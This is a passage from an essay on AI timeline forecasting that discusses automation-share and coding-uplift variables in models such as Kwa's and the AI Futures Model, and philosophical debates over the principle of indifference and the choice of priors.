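Here E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly gains in capability lead to more automation. An increase in log compute that raises the logit of f by 1 takes f from 50% to 73%, and repeating that increase takes f to 88%, then 95%, then 98%.

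Using the logit delays the point at which f reaches 99%. If f continued in a straight line at its average pace from 50% to 73%, it would go from 50% to 99% in about 2.1 steps of this size. With the logit, it takes 4.6 steps, and f never reaches 100%. Kwa chose the logit because he thinks that, once AI does more than half of the work, a given gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. He describes the assumption that full automation never happens as deliberately conservative.

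He also had to choose between v and its reciprocal. He puts a triangular prior on 1/v, between 1.5 and 4.2. If the triangle is symmetrical, its median implies that going from 50% to 73% takes a 17-fold increase in effective compute. With a symmetrical triangle on v over the equivalent range, the median implies a 9-fold increase. Going from 50% to 99% then takes 4.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute instead of 5.7, a difference of a little over a year at the 13x yearly growth with which his model starts.

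The median forecast of Kwa's model is that AI will be able to do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. Kwa found that β and 1/v affect this date much more than his other parameters. He doesn't put much weight on the exact date, because he spent only about 15 hours on the model and chose its parameters mostly by educated guesswork.

### Uplift minus one

*Coding uplift* measures how much AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the benefit from AI is the uplift minus 1. If uplift rises from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, it has grown by 17%, but the benefit has doubled. Uplift will take another 13 years to reach 10 if it keeps growing by 17% a year, but only four and a half years if the benefit keeps doubling every year.

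A similar choice caused one of the errors in the AI 2027 model. To estimate how much AI would speed up research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder, the code interpolated between the logarithms of the speeds at those two points, which were 1.1 and 8.5 in Lifland's version. Halfway there, the speed was 3.06. The critic extended the calculation backwards and got a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 before taking logarithms, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point and never gives a speed below 1. This correction alone delayed the median date by nine months.

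By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred uplift to time horizon for estimating how much effective compute full coding automation requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double and extend the trend until uplift is high enough. They explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Lifland et al. say that uplift minus 1 seems closer to growing exponentially in the logarithm of effective compute, although time horizon is easier to measure.

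Under Kwa's assumptions, this variable is the same as his. He treats tasks that AI can do as taking no time, so if AI can do a share f of the work, engineers have only the remaining 1 − f to do and uplift is 1/(1 − f). Subtracting 1 gives f/(1 − f), whose logarithm is the logit of f. For example, an uplift of 2 corresponds to an automated share of 50% and a logit of zero. The AI Futures Model allows AI work to substitute slightly for human work on other tasks, so the two variables don't match exactly there.

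Uplift is hard to estimate even when there is agreement on the variable. In an online discussion, Kwa used uplift to argue against the very late dates that follow from setting d to 1. He supposed that uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, equivalent to an automated share of 37.5%, and that the share was at most 20% a year earlier. On these assumptions, the logit of the share rose by at least 0.88 in a year. If it kept rising at the same pace relative to time horizon, AI would automate 95% of AI research at a horizon of 14 years, far below the 125 years in the AI Futures Model.

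One of that model's developers replied that there was too little evidence about uplift, or about the trend it follows, to support that conclusion. The figure of 1.6 was also out of date, and the developers' actual estimate was 1.8. Using 1.8 raises the yearly increase in the logit from 0.88 to 1.16, so a small correction to uplift makes automation a third faster.

Later evidence about the overall pace of AI progress is uncertain in the same way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not be surprising, according to METR. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 2.3, but the excess over the historical rate runs from 0.3 to 2, a factor of almost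 7. If that excess doubled every six months, it would take about 16 months to go from the low end to the high end.

After seeing this estimate, all the forecasters behind the update expected AI that could replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, the earliest forecast in the group was Daniel Kokotajlo's, which gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the probability of arrival in 2027 below 50%.

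## Whether the choice of variable is an empirical claim

The AI Futures Project came to prefer uplift minus 1 to time horizon partly because uplift minus 1 seemed to grow more steadily with effective compute. Someone who knew nothing about AI could not have given that reason. Critics of the principle of indifference argue that every choice of variable likewise needs a reason based on knowledge of the subject.

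### The charge of hidden knowledge

A prior that is uniform over one variable is uneven over most others. Ignorance gives no reason to prefer the first variable, so a person who prefers it must be using something they know, and their prior does not describe ignorance. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) argues that people can properly assign equal probabilities only if they know enough to identify the right way to divide the possibilities. He thinks any prior can at most be called a "partial ignorance prior".

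Norton makes the same objection to the log-uniform prior. Jaynes argued that two people who measure the same time in different units have the same knowledge and should therefore use the same prior, which has to be log-uniform. Norton replies that they also know how their units are related. If one uses minutes and the other seconds, both know that the first will get the smaller number. This difference plausibly doesn't matter, but Norton regards that as a weaker basis for the prior than a perfect symmetry.

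*On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a defence of Laplace's definition of probability, denies that the principle needs hidden empirical assumptions. Its example is a machine that tosses coins at ten speeds, starting with either heads or tails up. The principle assigns each of the 20 possible tosses a probability of 1/20. A symmetrical coin lands heads in ten of them, and a coin biased towards heads does so in more than ten. The principle therefore gives the right kind of answer for both coins, using only what the problem states about the machine and the coin.

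That defence works because the machine has ten separate settings. If it had a continuous dial, the description of the machine would not determine whether to spread probability evenly over the speed of the toss or over its energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed.

Even a prior based on calendar years depends on knowledge of history. Davidson considers the argument that the count of failures should start in 5000 BC instead of 1956, because people have tried to automate their work since society began. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. Davidson thinks the lower figure is misleading because technology changes much faster now than in ancient times. He therefore gives earlier years less weight, in proportion to world population, economic growth or technological progress. Depending on the measure, the nearly 7,000 years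 before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast rises to about 3%.

### Davidson's reason for counting percentages

When Davidson counts research instead of years, he makes each 1% increase in total researcher-years a trial. He derives this from a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find.

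His first assumption is that φ is less than 1. If it were 1, technology would improve by a percentage proportional to the number of researchers, so a growing workforce would make progress accelerate. Davidson cites evidence that the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

If φ is less than 1, A eventually grows as a power of total researcher-years, R:

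A ∝ R^(1/(1 − φ))

A 1% increase in R then raises A by about 2% if φ is 1/2, or by 0.5% if φ is −1. For any φ below 1, equal percentage increases in research bring equal percentage increases in technology. But if φ were exactly 1, each additional researcher-year would raise A by the same percentage, and Davidson's reasoning would make every researcher-year a trial. He rejected that definition, which gave a 71% chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule. His choice of variable therefore rests partly on economic data.

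He also assumes that each 1% increase in A has the same chance of producing AGI, partly because each such increase seems to involve a similar amount of qualitative progress. He mentions the alternative of giving equal chances to equal absolute increases. Suppose AGI will arrive somewhere between a technology level of 1 and a level of 16. His assumption gives each of the four doublings a 25% chance, while the alternative gives the first doubling 7% and the last 53%.

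Some evidence supports the first view. Davidson notes that innovation does not seem to have sped up as the workforce grew, whether people measure productivity growth or count life-changing discoveries. But this evidence concerns technology in general, and it is hard to say what would count as a 1% improvement in AI technology. Someone who measured A on a logarithmic scale would disagree with Davidson about which increases were equal. His assumption is therefore an empirical claim that nobody can test properly without an agreed measure of qualitative progress.

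Davidson openly calls his priors "semi-informative" and lists the assumptions behind them. The charge of hidden knowledge fairly describes his method, but it is an objection only to someone who presents such a prior as expressing pure ignorance.

### What four uniform priors assume

The usual variables in AI forecasts can be translated in the same way.

| Uniform prior on | What the forecaster assumes | What could test the assumption |
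|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | AGI is as likely to arrive in a year when compute grows by 41% as in a year when it grows fivefold | Whether past inventions came sooner when effort grew faster |
| Logarithm of training compute | Going from 10^27 to 10^28 operations is as likely to produce AGI as going from 10^37 to 10^38 | How much capabilities improve with each tenfold increase in compute when methods stay the same |
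| Logarithm of effective compute | The same, and a tenfold gain from algorithms is worth as much as ten times more computing | Whether models that reach the same effective compute in different ways can do the same tasks |
| Growth rate of capabilities | A doubling time of 2 to 2.4 months is as likely as one of 6 to 12 months | Whether growth rates in comparable technologies are spread evenly |

Some evidence already bears on the third assumption. Training on human feedback let a small model match a much larger one in raters' preferences, but not necessarily in knowledge. Better training can therefore match the effect of more compute on one measure but not on another.

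These tests check the reasons for choosing a variable, but they don't check a prior directly. AGI will arrive at most once, and arrival in 2031 would be compatible with all four priors. Someone could choose a variable for convenience, without believing the corresponding assumption. No evidence would then show that person to be wrong, but nobody else would have a reason to adopt their prior.

### Ignorance without probabilities

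Norton concludes that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. Most puzzles about the principle compare two descriptions that differ in some way, so one can argue that one of them is more natural. He therefore constructs a case in which the descriptions are perfectly symmetrical.

Suppose someone knows only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − x also lies between 0 and 1, and the same formula converts it back into x. If the person treats the two descriptions alike, x must be equally likely to be above or below 1/2. But another quantity,

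1 − √(2x − x²)

also lies between 0 and 1, and its formula also converts it back into x. It equals x when x is about 0.29, so treating these two descriptions alike makes x equally likely to be above or below 0.29. The two requirements leave no probability for values between 0.29 and 0.5. Norton shows that comparing them at other points eliminates the probability everywhere else, even though the total has to be 1.

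Jaynes recognized this danger in 1973, when he wrote that the wine and water problem might leave so much unspecified that no distribution could have all the required symmetries. According to Norton, Jaynes left out this admission in his last book and dismissed complete ignorance as too vague to define a problem.

Norton's alternative is to give the same degree of support to every statement that is neither logically true nor logically false. He argues for this in two ways. One is that ignorance must stay the same when we divide the possibilities more finely, and the other is that it must stay the same when we swap each statement with its negation. The reason for the second is that a person who has no idea whether a message says "sea" or "not sea" should believe both equally.

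A forecaster can do very little with this state, however. Norton acknowledges that it is neither additive nor open to Bayesian updating. "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2100" would have the same support, although the first cannot be true unless the second is. Norton also describes an approach developed by the philosopher Ben Eva, in which people decline to compare possibilities that exclude each other. "By 2100" can then have more support than "by 2030", but arrival in 2030 is not compared with arrival in 2060.

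Norton can correctly reply that AI forecasters are not completely ignorant, so they do not need to be in this state. But then his theory of complete ignorance gives little help to people who know something and want to work out how much probability their knowledge justifies.

### The variable that explains the others

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), the philosopher Michael Huemer keeps the principle of indifference but adds a rule for choosing the variable. The rule is to spread probability evenly over whichever facts are most basic in the order of explanation. For example, causes are more basic than their effects, and an object's parts more basic than the whole.

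Suppose Sue took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If the trip's duration is uniformly distributed, the probability that it took at most an hour and a half is 1/2. Her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and she finished within an hour and a half if it was at least 66.7. If speed is uniformly distributed instead, the probability is therefore 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, speed determines duration and not the other way round.

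Huemer supports his rule with a case that has a more obvious answer. Someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Indifference between on and off gives red a probability of 1/2, while indifference between the three colours gives it 1/3. Most people would choose 1/3, and the rule explains why, since the colour drawn determines whether the lamp is on.

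Climenhaga, another philosopher, argues for a similar structure, in which basic probabilities determine the rest much as an object's mass and gravitational acceleration determine its weight. He leaves open what determines the basic probabilities, so his account does not commit him to Huemer's uniform assignment.

For AI, Huemer's rule seems to favour growth rates over doubling times, since the rate of progress determines how long ten doublings take. In the example with doubling times of 2 to 12 months, a forecaster would then give a 60% probability to a doubling time of 4 months or less. But applying the rule means knowing which variable explains the other, and that can require evidence. If Sue had been driving a bus to a timetable, the planned length of the trip would have determined her speed. Similarly, if developers choose a release date and buy enough compute to meet their target by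 that date, the time available partly determines the growth rate.

Sometimes nobody knows the most basic level. Huemer's example is a chemist who assigns probabilities to arrangements of atoms and then learns that atoms have parts. He suggests using the most basic level one knows of and, if one discovers a deeper level, reassigning the probabilities from there. If people disagree about whether the deeper level exists, he suggests they could first give the competing theories equal probability. They would then have to decide how to divide up the theories.

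The rule has a more serious gap for AI forecasts, because it chooses between different quantities but not between different scales for the same quantity. Neither the number of operations AGI needs nor the logarithm of that number explains the other. Huemer accepts that his rule leaves some cases undecided, and forecasts differed most in this one, from one in ten billion to 50%.

Even for a series of trials, the choice of variable depends on a view about what chances are. Huemer argues that the chance of an outcome is more basic than the outcomes, so the prior should be uniform over the chance, as in Laplace's rule. But some philosophers think that chances and laws only summarize what happens. On that view, the individual events are more basic, and Huemer's rule gives every possible sequence of outcomes equal probability. Nobody could learn from experience, because the next result would be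 as likely to be a success as a failure whatever had happened before. Huemer counts this as a reason to reject that view of laws.

Huemer also thinks that a uniform prior over chances gives too little weight to strict laws, since it makes a chance of exactly 0 or 1 infinitely improbable. He considers giving a probability of 1/4 to the outcome being necessary and 1/4 to its being impossible, and spreading the other half evenly over the chances in between. For yearly trials of AGI since 1956, this prior would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.6%, so two applications of the same rule differ by a factor of more than 30. Huemer does not apply the prior to AGI, and he thinks it needs correction too, because a single success would raise the probability of another to 83%.

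### Priors as judgements

Subjective Bayesians, who follow the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, accept that priors contain knowledge and opinion. For them, a probability is one person's degree of belief. The probability axioms require a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other but do not determine which prior to start with. On this view, the choice of variable has no special importance. Anyone who has a prior over the edge length of a cube also has one over its volume, by the change-of-variable rule, and neither prior has to be uniform.

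On this view, a forecaster should state the prior and defend it. Davidson largely does this, although he starts from Laplace's rule. He admits that he weights his models by intuition, and his report includes a tool where readers can enter their own numbers. When his inputs imply a forecast he finds unreasonable, he sometimes adjusts them until both the inputs and the forecast seem acceptable.

The same method can help a forecaster who is unsure which variable to use. They can ask whether the 20% from a uniform prior over doubling time or the 60% from a uniform prior over growth rate is closer to what they believe about AI, and may end up with a prior that isn't uniform over either.

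Many critics think subjective Bayesians permit too much. Someone who gives equal probability to every sequence of successes and failures, and so never learns from experience, still satisfies the probability axioms. Subjective Bayesians often answer that people with different priors will come to agree as they gather data. Huemer points out that the theorems behind this answer exclude some coherent priors, including the one that prevents learning. After any finite amount of data, some of the priors they do allow will still give probabilities that differ by any chosen amount.

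A subjective Bayesian can still criticize an odd prior by showing what it implies. Under the prior that rules out learning from past failures, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in each year from 1956, which few people would defend. This kind of argument often works, but only because people share many judgements about what is reasonable. They share fewer about AGI, so two forecasters who understand what their priors imply may still disagree.

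### Holding a set of priors

In a 2005 passage reproduced in *indifference principle*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson writes that being able to treat a statement as risky, with definite odds, instead of merely uncertain, is a "cognitive achievement". He thinks the principle of indifference makes it trivial. James Joyce and other philosophers propose that people with little evidence should hold *imprecise credences*, meaning a set of priors instead of one. A forecaster who cannot choose between doubling time and growth rate could report a probability of 20% to 60% and update every prior in the set as evidence arrives.

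A range of probabilities can be enough for a decision. Suppose a company can pay $10 million for a precaution that will save it $100 million if the doubling time is 4 months or less. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of such a doubling time is above 10%, as it is under every prior in the set. If the precaution costs $40 million, the threshold rises to 40%, which only some of the priors exceed, so the company needs some further rule.

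Roger White objected in 2010 with a puzzle about a coin. Suppose someone's set of priors gives a statement every probability from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows whether the statement is true writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend paints over the coin's markings so that nobody can tell which side is heads, then tosses the coin, and it lands with the statement face up.

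Before looking, the person gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2. After seeing the statement face up, they know that the coin landed heads if and only if the statement is true. By Bayes' theorem, a prior that gave the statement a probability of q now gives heads a probability of q, so the probability of heads has spread from 1/2 to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up. The person therefore knew in advance that looking at the coin would make them less definite about a fair toss, which White finds absurd.

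Joyce replies that this is the right response to evidence whose meaning is unclear. Seeing the statement face up is evidence for heads if the statement is probably true, and for tails if it is probably false. Someone who does not know which applies has no good reason to stay at 1/2. A person with a single prior of 1/2 for the statement does stay there, but only by assuming that the two possibilities balance. I think most readers will find this convincing about the coin, but it has the odd consequence that someone might prefer not to look.

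Using a set of priors does not entirely avoid the choice of variable either. Suppose someone wants to treat equal intervals of a cube's edge length alike, and equal intervals of its face area alike, by giving each the same range of probabilities, from a to b. The edge is either up to 1 cm or between 1 and 2 cm, and the area falls into one of four intervals, each 1 square centimetre wide. An edge of up to 1 cm is the same event as an area of up to 1 square centimetre, so all six intervals must have probabilities from a to b. But an edge above 1 cm covers three of the area intervals, so every prior gives it a probability of at least 3a. Its lowest probability must also be a, so a must be 0, and b must then be 1. Susanna Rinard published a version of this argument in 2014.

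A range from 0 to 1 gives no information about the cube, and evidence cannot narrow it. An observation that multiplies the odds of an event by 1,000 raises a prior of one in a billion to one in a million, but the range still extends down to 0 because the set also contains far smaller priors. Defenders of imprecise credences therefore usually exclude extreme priors, which takes judgement.

One participant in an online discussion of an AI timelines model applied this approach to forecasts. If a modeller has no reason to choose between 40 and 50 for some median, the participant would include both numbers and everything between them. The participant still thought that AI was progressing too fast for a median of 2060 to be reasonable, but trusted this intuition only because it came from long familiarity with timelines research, and a newcomer with the same intuition would have had much less justification.

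The participant wanted modellers to publish imprecise but quantitative forecasts. A modeller in the discussion agreed that nobody can determine the parameters precisely, but valued the model because it provides a framework and makes the reasoning visible. The two aims seem compatible. Changing only the parameter d can move the AI Futures Model's forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049, and a modeller with no good reason to prefer one value of d could report that range.

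### Averaging needs weights

A forecaster who wants a single number can average the answers from several variables. A uniform prior on doubling time gives 20% and a uniform prior on growth rate gives 60%, for an average of 40%. Adding the log-uniform prior (39%) and a uniform prior on the yearly growth factor (90%) raises the average to 52%. The average therefore depends on which variables the forecaster includes and on the decision to weight them equally.

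A longer list does not solve this problem, as the cube factory shows. A uniform prior on the nth power of the edge gives an edge of at most 1 cm a probability of (1/2)^n. The average of these probabilities is 0.29 for the first three powers and 0.10 for the first ten, and it approaches zero as the list grows.

Someone could limit n to between 1 and 3, allow fractional powers, and spread the weights evenly over n, which gives an average of 0.27. But they could just as easily start from the volume and describe the edge as its 1/3 power, which makes 1/n the natural label. Spreading the weights evenly over 1/n gives an average of 0.34. So the forecaster again has to choose which variable should be uniform, this time for the weights.

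Averaging is still useful for recording a judgement. It keeps a forecaster from ignoring a possibility to which one model assigns substantial probability, because if that model has a 30% weight, the averaged probability is at least 30% of the model's own. Davidson's mixture of trial definitions is useful in this way.

### What data can settle

Data can make the choice of prior unimportant, but the only direct data about the arrival of AGI are years in which it did not arrive. Davidson concludes that this record is weak evidence. With yearly trials and one virtual success, the probability of 64 failures is 61% if the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 94% if it is 1/1000. The record therefore changes the odds between these two priors by a factor of only about 1.5, and their forecasts for 2036 still differ widely, at 8.9% and 1.5%. Davidson adds that, within his framework, a forecast much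 below 5% has to come mainly from an expectation, formed before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Forecasters have much better data about some of the inputs to their models. They can measure the growth of training compute and the price of computation from many systems over many years. METR's measurements of time horizons reduced the gap between the results of a uniform prior on doubling time and a uniform prior on growth rate from 40 percentage points to 6. But these data show how fast a trend has been, not whether it will continue.

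The evidence is thinner for algorithmic progress, where published estimates run from about 3x to 60x a year, and for the effect of AI on AI research. It is thinnest for the compute AGI requires, because training runs that didn't produce AGI can rule out only low values, and only for the methods developers have tried.

For a rough sense of how much these differences matter, suppose physical compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year from the 5 × 10^26 operations of the largest training runs of 2025, and methods stay the same. If AGI needs 10^35 operations, the wait is about 12 to 14 years, depending on the growth rate. If growth is instead fixed at about 4.5-fold a year but the requirement could be anything from 10^30 to 10^40, the wait could be anywhere from about 5 to 20 years. More precise measurements of compute growth would narrow the first range but not the second. A training run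 of 10^30 operations that failed to produce AGI would begin to narrow the second, but at that growth rate developers couldn't attempt one for about five years.
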